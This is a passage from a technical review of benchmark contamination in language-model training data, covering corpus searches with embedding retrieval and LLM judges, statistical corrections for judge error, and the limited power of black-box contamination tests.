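| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 2.8% | 40.1% | 1.5% to 33.0% |
| MBPP (short Python tasks) | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.0% to 1.8% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming contests) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

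The two extremes for GSM8K come from consecutive crawls. A single page that reproduces the test set could cause such a jump, and a 1% random sample of documents would miss that page 99 times out of 100. An auditor therefore can't assume that a rate from one crawl applies to the next.

A match can also occur when a corpus doesn't contain the benchmark question. For tasks about a passage of text, contributors to the website are supposed to search for the passage instead of the question. If the SQuAD figures follow the same rule, they show only that a corpus contains the source passages, not the questions or answers.

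Exact matching of long questions produces few false matches and requires no judgment about meaning, and a search of the whole corpus has no sampling error. The exact copies that Spiesberger and colleagues found in Olmo 3's data are therefore their firmest result. The copies came from ZebraLogic, a benchmark of 1,000 logic puzzles, and were in the data for the model's last training stage. Its ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during that stage, and Spiesberger and colleagues think the copies probably caused the increase.

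### Searching by meaning

Spiesberger and colleagues also searched for semantic duplicates. They count a training text as a semantic duplicate of a test question if learning to solve the task in the text is enough to solve the question. For example, one MBPP task is to write a function that checks whether two lists share an element, and a task in the training data is to list all the shared elements. Anyone who can solve the second task can solve the first, although the two texts have little wording in common.

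They searched all the data used to turn the Olmo 3 base model into an assistant, and a 1% random sample of the data used to train the base model. This came to about 260 gigabytes of text. The search had three steps:

1. A language model converted each text into a list of numbers called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings tend to have similar embeddings, and a measure called cosine similarity compares them.
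2. For each test question and each of the five training datasets, the search took the 0.1% of texts with the most similar embeddings. It kept 100 of these, either the most similar or a random selection.
3. Google's Gemini 3 Flash judged whether each of these texts was a duplicate of the question.

Every MBPP question had at least one semantic duplicate among the 100 most similar texts in each dataset. In CodeForces, a benchmark of competitive programming problems, 75.9% of the 468 questions did too. For MuSR, a benchmark of murder mysteries and other reasoning problems, the highest similarity was only about 0.4, and a manual check found no duplicates.

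The embedding step works like blocking in record linkage. It makes the search feasible but misses any duplicate outside the top 0.1%. Unlike MinHash with banding, it has no formula for the probability of missing a duplicate, so an auditor would have to measure that probability with planted duplicates.

Similar embeddings alone are poor evidence of duplication. In the Olmo 3 data, fewer than 1% of pairs with a similarity below about 0.35 were duplicates, compared with 60 to 85% of pairs above 0.8. In *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report*, Weerawardhena, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) compared CyberMetric-500, a cybersecurity benchmark, with Tülu 3, a general training dataset. Embedding similarity flagged 28% of the benchmark, but only 0.6% remained after a language model had checked the matches. Texts about cybersecurity share so much vocabulary that unrelated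 questions look alike.

The judge can also remove true matches. Weerawardhena and colleagues checked a dataset built from the tasks in another cybersecurity benchmark. For one part of that benchmark, exact matching flagged 83.1% of the questions. Embedding search followed by a judge, which is meant to find more kinds of duplicates, flagged only 74.9%.

### What standard filters remove

Spiesberger and colleagues ran their confirmed duplicate pairs through the filters that developers describe in their model documentation, along with some standard alternatives. The table shows the percentage of pairs that each filter would have removed.

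| Filter | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Match of 50 characters, as used for GPT-4 | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| Shared run of 13 words, as used for GPT-3 | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3's full procedure | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5's full procedure | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| MinHash at a similarity of 0.8, with a check for shared runs of 13 | 0.09% | 0.00% |
| All filters combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

These figures probably understate how well filters work on raw data. The Olmo team had filtered the corpus before the audit, so it may have already removed the duplicates that are easiest to catch. Still, the figures show that a developer can run a standard filter, report it truthfully, and still train on many semantic duplicates.

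The low percentages follow from the kinds of duplicates in the sample. A language model classified 63% of the CodeForces pairs as different problems solved by the same algorithm, and only 15% as near-verbatim restatements. For MBPP, the figures were 43% and 2%. Someone who doesn't count different problems with the same algorithm as duplicates would report much less contamination from the same search.

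### Nvidia's audit and its planted test

Nvidia used a similar method to clean the data for its own models, and tested the method on contamination it had created itself. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a search of the company's post-training data for questions from 30 benchmarks. The search selects candidates by shared wording as well as embeddings. A language model then classifies each match as a direct copy, a paraphrase, a leaked answer, a leaked method or something harmless, and rates its severity.

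Nvidia removed 20,671 training samples with severe matches, about 0.09% of the data. These samples matched 1,808 benchmark questions, 6.0% of the total, in 22 of the 30 benchmarks. Such a small share of the samples could match a much larger share of the questions because there were about 23 million samples but only about 30,000 questions.

To test the judge, Nvidia produced over 10,000 altered versions of questions from two benchmarks, Terminal-Bench 2.1 and GPQA Diamond. The 13 kinds of alteration ranged from random typing errors to translations and abstract restatements. Nvidia mixed these with a similar number of unrelated texts on the same subjects. The judge correctly flagged 87.5% of the altered Terminal-Bench questions and 79.1% of the altered GPQA questions. It wrongly flagged one of the unrelated texts.

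If the judge also caught between 79.1% and 87.5% of the real contamination, then roughly 3,000 to 5,500 contaminated samples remain in the cleaned data. This estimate leaves out anything the search never passed to the judge. It also assumes that real duplicates are as easy to recognize as the planted ones, which came directly from the benchmark questions.

### Correcting for the judge's errors

Because the judge makes mistakes in both directions, the share of pairs it accepts isn't the share that are duplicates. Let *s* be its sensitivity, the proportion of true duplicates that it accepts, which is the same as recall. Let *f* be its false-positive rate, the proportion of non-duplicates that it accepts. If the true share of duplicates is *π*, the expected observed share is *πs* + (1 − *π*)*f*. Solving for *π* gives

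true rate = (observed rate − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

Spiesberger and colleagues measured these error rates on 190 pairs they labelled by hand. The judge accepted at least 96% of pairs that posed the same task. But when the test question was a special case of the training text, it missed 30.4% of pairs for CodeForces and 16.5% for MBPP. It accepted at most 5.5% of the pairs in any category of non-duplicates.

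With the least favourable of these rates, a sensitivity of 70% and a false-positive rate of 5.5%, an observed 10% corrects to 0.045/0.645, or about 7%. An observed 5% corrects to a negative number, because a judge with these error rates would flag 5.5% of pairs even in a corpus with no duplicates. An auditor who sees 5% therefore can't distinguish it from zero.

The judge's verdict works like a field in the Fellegi–Sunter model, with sensitivity *s* in place of *m* and false-positive rate *f* in place of *u*. If a judge has 70% sensitivity and a 5.5% false-positive rate, its acceptance multiplies the odds of a match by about 13. If one candidate in 1,000 is a duplicate, an accepted pair still has only about a 1.3% chance of being a duplicate. In Nvidia's test, the false-positive rate was about one in 10,000, so acceptance multiplied the odds by almost 8,000. When most candidates are not duplicates,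 a low false-positive rate matters far more than high sensitivity.

### From pairs to questions

A question counts as contaminated if the judge accepts even one of its candidates, so false matches accumulate. Suppose a question has 100 candidates, none of which are duplicates, and the judge's errors are independent. With a false-positive rate of 5.5%, the probability of at least one false match is

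1 − 0.945¹⁰⁰,

which is more than 99.6%. An audit with these error rates would declare almost every question contaminated whatever the corpus contained.

At the same time, missed duplicates matter less. If a question has three duplicates among its candidates and the judge has a 70% chance of recognizing each, it finds at least one 97% of the time. Spiesberger and colleagues conclude from their validation that their prevalence estimates are lower bounds, because the judge misses more duplicates than it wrongly reports. That reasoning applies to the share of pairs that are duplicates and doesn't automatically extend to the share of questions that have a duplicate.

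The false-positive rate in the actual search must have been far below 5.5%. With 100 candidates from each of five datasets, the 468 CodeForces questions have up to 234,000 candidate pairs, and the study lists 1,150 of these as confirmed duplicates. Even if all 1,150 were false matches, the false-positive rate would be only about 0.5%.

That is still too high to guarantee the figure of 76%. With 500 independent candidates per question, a false-positive rate of 0.3% would give 78% of questions a false match. To keep that share below 1%, the rate would have to be under one in 50,000. Some of the CodeForces duplicates are clearly real, since the standard filters flagged 125 of the 1,150 from their wording alone. It is unclear how many of the other pairs are real and how many questions depend on them.

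Checking only the most similar text for each question avoids most of this problem, because each question then has a single chance of a false match. The judge accepted that text for about 90% of MBPP questions and 28.4% of CodeForces questions. Assuming a false-positive rate of 5.5% and perfect sensitivity, the corrected shares are 89% and 24%. The finding that MBPP is heavily contaminated therefore doesn't depend on the judge being very accurate. For CodeForces, the evidence is strong for about a quarter of the questions and weaker for the rest of the 76%.

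### The second judge

To reduce false matches, Spiesberger and colleagues had a stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro, check the accepted pairs. It judged whether the training text supplies an important part of the algorithm needed for the test question. This standard is looser than their definition of a duplicate, which requires that learning to solve the problem in the training text be enough to solve the test question.

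The paper doesn't report a separate error rate for this second pass. If both models had a false-positive rate of 5.5% and made mistakes independently, the combined rate would be 0.055², or about 0.3%. At that rate, false matches alone could produce a figure close to 76%.

Independence is also unlikely, for several reasons:

- The second model reads the first model's explanation before it decides. Its instructions warn that the explanation may be wrong, but a persuasive mistake could still mislead it.
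- Both models are versions of Gemini, so they may misunderstand the same problems.
- Candidates for one question resemble each other. If the judge misreads the question, it can make the same mistake with many of them.

Asking the same judge repeatedly doesn't solve this. When Spiesberger and colleagues ran the first judge ten times on each labelled pair, its answers mostly agreed, scoring 0.78 for CodeForces and 0.90 for MBPP, where 1 is perfect agreement. A majority vote would therefore repeat most of its errors.

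Dependence can also make the result better. Suppose the judge misreads 11% of questions and wrongly accepts half of the candidate matches for those questions, but makes no mistakes on the others. Its average false-positive rate is still 5.5%, but only about 11% of questions have a false match instead of nearly all. An auditor who knows only the average rate can't tell which situation applies, and so can't reliably use it to correct the share of questions with a match.

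### A Bayesian version

The simple correction treats the judge's error rates as exact. A Bayesian analysis can treat them as unknown and estimate them from the hand-labelled pairs. For CodeForces, the reported percentages correspond to 23 labelled pairs in each category. The judge accepted 16 of the 23 pairs in which the test question was a special case, and one of the 69 non-duplicates. With uniform priors, the 95% credible intervals are about 49% to 84% for sensitivity and 0.3% to 7.7% for the false-positive rate.

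Suppose an auditor runs the judge on 1,000 new pairs and it accepts 100. The auditor draws many combinations of sensitivity, false-positive rate and true rate, and weights each by how well it explains both the labels and the 100 acceptances. The simple correction puts the true rate at about 13%, but the 95% interval runs from roughly 3% to 19%. Judging 100,000 pairs instead of 1,000 would narrow the interval only to about 4% to 18%, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the small number of labels.

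This interval relies on the labelled pairs resembling the pairs the auditor wants to judge. Spiesberger and colleagues labelled equal numbers from each category, while most real candidates are unrelated to the question. The judge rejected all 23 unrelated CodeForces pairs, so its real false-positive rate could be very low, but 23 pairs are too few to show this. By the rule of three, an auditor would need about 3,000 labelled non-duplicates with no errors to show that the rate is below 0.1%.

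To estimate a share of questions, the model would also need a separate false-positive rate for each question, drawn from a distribution that describes how much these rates vary. Estimating that distribution requires several labelled pairs for each of many questions, and the published labels weren't designed for this.

Experts could check whole questions instead of isolated pairs, which is more direct. About 355 CodeForces questions have at least one accepted match, with an average of about three each. Suppose experts draw 100 of these questions at random, read all their matches and confirm a duplicate for 90. The estimated share of all CodeForces questions with a confirmable duplicate is then about 68%, with a 95% interval of 63% to 72%. At two minutes a pair, the check would take about 11 hours. The interval accounts for dependence between errors on the same question because the experts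 assess each question as a whole. The estimate would still be too low if the search or the judge missed duplicates.

The same reasoning suggests that Nvidia's 6.0% is a fairly stable estimate under its own definition. If about 3% of judged pairs were severe and each removed sample had one such match, the judge examined roughly 690,000 pairs. An error rate of one in 10,000 would produce about 70 false matches, and a rate of about 5.6 in 10,000, the upper end of the 95% interval, would produce about 390. If each of those 390 affected a different question, the true figure would be 4.7%. If instead every contaminated question had only one matching sample and the judge missed 21% of these matches, it would be 7.6%. This range accounts for the judge's errors in the planted test. False matches may be more common among real candidates, because they resemble the benchmark questions more closely than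 random texts on the same subject do.

### How much precision matters

The usefulness of a more precise contamination rate depends on how strongly contamination affects scores, and the measured effects vary widely. In one set of experiments, Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half of a benchmark's questions, then tested it on both halves and on a related benchmark. The table shows the percentage-point change in accuracy. For MuSR and ZebraLogic, it gives results for one of the several types of semantic duplicate they tried.

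| Training data | Duplicated half | Other half | Related benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, exact copies | +21.9 | +21.3 | −0.6 |
| MuSR, semantic duplicates | +21.5 | +21.9 | +1.5 |
| ZebraLogic, exact copies | +11.5 | +6.5 | −0.6 |
| ZebraLogic, paraphrases | +2.3 | −0.7 | −0.8 |
| MBPP, exact copies | +16.6 | +2.4 | −6.1 |
| MBPP, semantic duplicates | +8.7 | +7.2 | +11.7 |

The contamination rate was 50% in every row, but the effect on the uncontaminated half ranged from zero to about 22 points. Training on texts that had similar embeddings but weren't duplicates improved scores little or not at all, and it lowered the ZebraLogic score by 14 points. False matches therefore make contamination look more common without inflating scores.

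The MuSR results also show a weakness in a common check, in which developers remove the contaminated questions from a benchmark and compare the new score with the old one. *IronLLM* (2026), a report on compact language models, gives differences of no more than 2.5 points for most benchmarks and concludes that contamination had limited impact. But in the MuSR experiment with exact copies, training on the duplicates raised accuracy on both the duplicated half and the other half by more than 21 points. Accuracy on the two halves differed by only 0.6 points, so removing the contaminated half would have left almost all the inflation in place.

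The experiment at a more realistic rate raised accuracy on unduplicated MuSR questions by 10 to 11 points, but this result also needs qualification. The rate was four duplicates per 10,000 training examples for each duplicated question, so duplicates of the 125 questions together made up 5% of the training examples. The rate came from MBPP because the Olmo 3 data contained no natural duplicates of MuSR. Olmo 3 showed no gain after five passes through the data but did after ten, partly because the uncontaminated model's accuracy had fallen from 57.4% to 51.0%. The contaminated model's final score of 62.4% was only five points above the uncontaminated model's score after five passes.

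Models can also forget contaminated benchmark questions during later training. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 1.6 billion parameters and showed them benchmark questions up to 144 times. The Chinchilla scaling laws recommend about 20 tokens of training text per parameter to make the best use of a fixed computing budget. At that amount, even minor contamination inflated scores. With more than five times as much text, models could forget questions that they had seen 144 times. Bordt and colleagues estimate that many large models, including Llama 3 405B, have forgotten the data from the beginning of their training.

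In the realistic MuSR experiment, by contrast, the model was trained on only about 40 duplicates of each affected question, four in each of ten passes. Its score still rose because the duplicates were in the last stage of training, with no later data to weaken their effect. The two findings are compatible, and they imply that an audit should report contamination separately for each training stage. A duplicate in the post-training data that Nvidia searched is more likely to affect a score than one from early in the base model's training.

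Narrowing the estimate of the contamination rate from 60–80% to 68–72% would therefore do little to help someone adjust a benchmark score, because the effect of a given rate can differ by 20 points. Precision matters much more when a developer says that a benchmark is absent from its data. One confirmed duplicate refutes that claim, but a judge that wrongly accepts 5.5% of pairs will report false duplicates for almost any benchmark. Finding no duplicates doesn't prove that the benchmark is absent, and *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gives the same warning about tests of models' outputs.

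## Testing for contamination without access to the training data

Most developers don't disclose their training data, as Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2026) note in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, so outside auditors have to test the model instead. Language models tend to assign higher probabilities to text they were trained on. An auditor can calculate the probability a model assigns to each benchmark question and check whether these probabilities are unusually high. But it is hard to know what they would have been if the model had never been trained on the benchmark.

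### Seen and unseen questions

Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, treat a benchmark's scores as a mixture. Let α be the share of questions that the model saw in training, *P*₀ the distribution of scores for unseen questions, and *P*₁ the distribution for seen ones. The score of a randomly chosen question then has the distribution

(1 − α)*P*₀ + α*P*₁.

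Fellegi–Sunter linkage treats pairs of records as a mixture of matches and non-matches, much as a contamination test can treat benchmark questions as a mixture of seen and unseen ones. In record linkage, the analyst has both records in every pair. Almost all random pairs are non-matches, so the analyst can use them to estimate how often records of different people agree, and clerks can review the doubtful pairs. But an auditor of a closed model can't inspect pairs this way, because they have the benchmark question and not the training text.

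The scores alone can't reveal α, because high scores could mean that the benchmark is contaminated or just that its text is easy to predict. The auditor has to supply controls, which are questions the model certainly hasn't seen and questions it certainly has, both otherwise similar to the benchmark. If the average score is *A* for the benchmark, *C* for the clean controls and *S* for the seen ones, then

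α = (*A* − *C*)/(*S* − *C*).

This estimate has the same form as the correction for a judge's errors in a corpus search. With averages of 0.53, 0.50 and 0.60, the estimated share is 30%. If unseen questions from this benchmark would average 0.52 rather than 0.50, the share is about 13%.

The mixture model also assumes that training on some questions doesn't change the scores on the others, but that isn't always true. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained a model on half of MuSR, its accuracy rose about as much on the other half as on the half used for training.

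### The smallest share a test can detect

How well a test works depends on the separation between seen and unseen questions. Shihab and colleagues measure this with *e*, the difference between the two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the unseen scores. If only a share α of the benchmark is seen, its average moves by only α*e* standard deviations. By chance alone, the average of *m* questions varies by about 1/√*m* standard deviations. Contamination therefore moves the average by

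α × *e* × √*m*

standard errors. For a false alarm rate of 5%, the test should flag a benchmark only if its average is at least 1.645 standard errors above the clean average. To exceed that threshold 80% of the time, the expected shift has to be about 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.486 before rounding. The smallest share that the test can reliably detect is then

2.486/(*e*√*m*).

With an *e* of 0.5 and 1,000 questions, this is 2.486/(0.5 × 31.6), or about 16%. If the model had seen 10% of the questions, the test would miss the contamination about half the time. Halving the detectable share takes four times as many questions, and an auditor usually can't add questions to an existing benchmark.

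| Separation *e* | 100 questions | 1,000 questions | 5,000 questions | 1,000 questions and 250 clean controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 99% | 31% | 14% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 16% | 7% | 35% |
| 1 | 25% | 8% | 4% | 18% |

The columns without controls are calculated as if the auditor knew the clean average exactly. In the last column, the auditor estimates it from 250 control questions, and the error in that estimate more than doubles the detectable share. With an *e* of 0.5 and 250 controls, even an unlimited number of benchmark questions wouldn't bring the detectable share below 31%.

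A better scoring method can increase *e*, but only up to a limit set by how differently the model responds to seen and unseen questions. Shihab and colleagues prove that if the product of α, this limit and √*m* is close to zero, no test can detect contamination much more often than it raises false alarms.

To see how the separation, *e*, depends on the kind of contamination, they trained a small model, Pythia-160m, on four copies each of questions from the SQuAD reading benchmark. Compared with a model given the same training without the questions, the separation was 1.01 for exact copies, 0.70 for paraphrases and 0.44 for questions with their words shuffled. Training on the answers alone had no measurable effect. In a benchmark of 1,000 questions, the smallest detectable share of contaminated questions would be about 8% for exact copies and 11% for paraphrases. The separation would probably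 be smaller for questions that a model saw early in training and partly forgot.

The same quantities give a rough interval for α. With an *e* of 0.5, 1,000 questions and an exactly known clean average, the 95% interval extends about 12 percentage points on either side of the estimate. If the clean average is instead estimated from 250 clean controls, the interval extends about 28 points on either side.

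Neither interval accounts for controls that don't match the benchmark. If the benchmark's text is naturally easier to predict than the controls by a tenth of a standard deviation, the estimated share is too high by 0.1/0.5, or 20 percentage points, however many questions there are. With 1,000 questions and a known average for the controls, this mismatch would make the test flag a clean benchmark about 94% of the time.

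### Good power curves and bad sample sizes

Shihab and colleagues tested whether an auditor could measure *e* on controls and use it to predict a test's power. In six combinations of models and texts, the predicted detection rates fitted the observed ones well, with an *R*² of 0.83 to 0.98. However, the seen and unseen texts came from different collections, and a classifier that read only the texts ranked a seen text above an unseen one about 95% of the time. The test could therefore have been detecting differences in subject matter rather than the model's memory of the texts.

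Shihab and colleagues fixed this by splitting collections at random and training models on one half of each. Nine of the twelve setups passed their checks. For each of these, they used the formula to calculate how many texts a test would need for an 80% chance of detecting a seen share of 20%. The results ranged from 14 to 72 texts, which was too few in all nine cases, and the actual detection rates ranged from 1% to 74%. They think the normal approximation behind the formula is probably inaccurate for such small samples, though they haven't isolated the cause.

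Choosing the sample size by simulating the test worked better than using the formula. Simulation gave larger sample sizes, which produced detection rates of 79% to 92% in eight of the nine setups. In the ninth, where the formula's sample size had produced a detection rate of 1%, simulation found no adequate size.

The nine setups were also unusually favorable, with separations between 1.7 and 3.5. When Shihab and colleagues used SQuAD questions in the same design, the separation was only 0.5 to 0.6 in the setups that passed their checks. According to the formula, no number of audited questions would have reached the target with 250 clean controls.

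They also derived a lower bound on α that is correct at least 95% of the time if the controls match. On texts with scores between 0 and 1, the bound never rose above zero, and a bound of zero is always correct but can't help anyone judge a developer's claim. With 512 audited texts and 250 clean controls, the bound subtracts about 0.17 from the observed difference in average scores to allow for chance. The averages for seen and unseen texts differed by only 0.11 to 0.26, so if the model had seen 20% of the audited texts, the observed difference would be about 0.05 at most. To certify a share of 10 to 20%, an auditor would need roughly 3,500 to 79,000 texts in each group.

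All of this requires controls that outsiders generally can't obtain for a closed model. Shihab and colleagues point out that without these controls or further assumptions, an auditor can't determine either *e* or α.

### Three tests on 25 models

Published contamination tests perform poorly when auditors use them on benchmarks. In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) ran three of them on 25 models with up to 27 billion parameters, using data they knew each model had or had not seen. The tests gave the right answer in 201 of 335 cases (60%) and were wrong or inconclusive in the rest. According to the study's tables, the model had not seen the data in at least 214 of the cases, so an auditor who always answered "not seen" would have been right more often than the tests.

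LLM Dataset Inference compares the suspect data with similar data that the model hasn't seen. It was right in 28 of 32 cases on Pythia models and parts of their training corpus, the Pile. It did worse on OLMo 2, an open model trained on the training questions of GSM8K but not those of MMLU or DROP, because it flagged all three sets at every model size. Zarzecki and colleagues suggest that a benchmark's training and test questions can differ in difficulty or style, so one set isn't a matched control for the other. Such a mismatch can make a test flag clean data.

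Post-Hoc Dataset Inference tries to replace real controls with text written by a language model. With 2,000 documents from each part of the Pile, it was right in only 12 of 32 cases, because the synthetic text was easy to distinguish from the real text. It was right in 23 cases when the generator was trained on nearly the full data, but a benchmark rarely contains enough text for that.

Zawalski and colleagues proposed the third test, CoDeC. It measures the probability a model assigns to a text, then measures it again with another text from the same dataset placed in front. The extra text usually helps the model predict what follows if the dataset is unfamiliar, but it adds little if the dataset is familiar and can disrupt what the model has memorized. The CoDeC score is the share of texts that become less probable when the extra text is added.

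Zawalski and colleagues tested CoDeC on 13 models with known training data. A training dataset scored higher than an unseen one 99.9% of the time, compared with 76 to 90% for older methods. In a later comparison, *Uncovering the Tells* (2026) reports that CoDeC detected 110 of 129 seen datasets and wrongly flagged 9 of 179 unseen ones. But in the Pile experiment by Zarzecki and colleagues, it flagged all 32 cases, even though the models had not been trained on half of them.

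These results are compatible because the two studies used different kinds of unseen data. Zawalski and colleagues used datasets published after the training data, such as recent news and new benchmarks, while Zarzecki and colleagues used held-out text from the same sources as the training data. CoDeC detects whether a model is familiar with a kind of text, and a model can be familiar with a benchmark's format and style without having been trained on a particular question. When Zawalski and colleagues trained a Pythia model on some MMLU questions, its scores on other MMLU questions also became very high.

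The CoDeC score is therefore not an estimate of α, even though both are percentages. If 850 of 1,000 texts become less probable, the score is 85%, with a 95% sampling interval of about 83% to 87%. That interval does not measure how many of the questions the model saw. The score can also fail for reasons unrelated to training data. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B scored above 99% on every dataset, apparently because its training for chat and reasoning had made it poor at continuing ordinary text.

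### From a Bayes factor to a probability

In *The Illusion of Reasoning*, Lan, Cao and colleagues (2026) make a model answer mathematics questions without writing out any reasoning. They then compare its accuracy on the benchmark with its accuracy on rewritten versions that have different numbers and a different story. A model that has memorized the answers should do better on the originals. They convert the test result into what they call Contamination Confidence.

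A statistical test gives a p-value for the difference. To turn this into a probability, Lan and colleagues need a Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the result is if the benchmark is contaminated than if it is clean. It works like the ratio for an agreement pattern in record linkage. Its exact value depends on how contaminated models behave, so they use an upper bound instead. For a p-value *p* below about 0.37, the bound is

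1/(−2.718 × *p* × ln *p*).

A p-value of 0.05 multiplies the odds of contamination by at most about 2.5. Lan and colleagues assume a 50% prior probability of contamination, so the Bayes factor equals the posterior odds.

GPT-4o correctly answered 38.0% of the original questions in the MATH-500 benchmark and 32.9% of the rewritten ones. On GSM8K, it correctly answered 55.7% of the original questions and 53.0% of the rewritten ones. The difference on GSM8K was smaller for GPT-5.1, which scored 54.9% and 53.7%. The table gives the highest possible probability of contamination under other priors.

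| Result | Bayes factor, at most | Prior of 1% | Prior of 10% | Prior of 50% | Prior of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o on MATH-500 | about 60 | 38% | 87% | 98% | 99.8% |
| GPT-4o on GSM8K | 5.9 | 6% | 40% | 86% | 98% |
| GPT-5.1 on GSM8K | 1.2 | 1% | 12% | 55% | 92% |

Depending on the prior, the conclusion about whether GPT-4o's training data contains GSM8K ranges from "almost certainly clean" to "almost certainly contaminated" on the same evidence. Searches of open corpora could inform the prior, but the share of GSM8K they find varies widely between web crawls.

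The p-value also doesn't account for rewritten questions that are harder than the originals. In a sample of 100 GSM8K questions, human raters judged five of the rewritten versions harder and two easier. At most, that imbalance could explain a difference of three percentage points, slightly more than GPT-4o's.

Because the bound is never below 1, the calculated probability can't fall below the prior. With a prior of 50%, a clean benchmark scores about 0.5, so the score isn't calibrated as a probability. A low score is also weak evidence that a benchmark is clean. Lan and colleagues trained a model on paraphrases of half of a mathematics benchmark. With 50 questions from that half, the accuracy-based score was 0.58, close to the 0.55 for the unseen half. With 500 questions, the score for the paraphrased half was 0.999.

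When a test's error rates have been measured, they can be used to calculate a Bayes factor, which can lower the probability of contamination as well as raise it. The detection rates in *Uncovering the Tells* imply that a CoDeC flag multiplies the odds that a model saw a dataset by about 17, and that a result without a flag divides them by about 6. A prior of 10% therefore rises to 65% after a flag and falls to just under 2% without one. These figures hold only for datasets like those in the comparison. In the Pile experiment, CoDeC flagged seen and unseen data equally often, so the Bayes factor is 1 and a flag leaves the prior unchanged.
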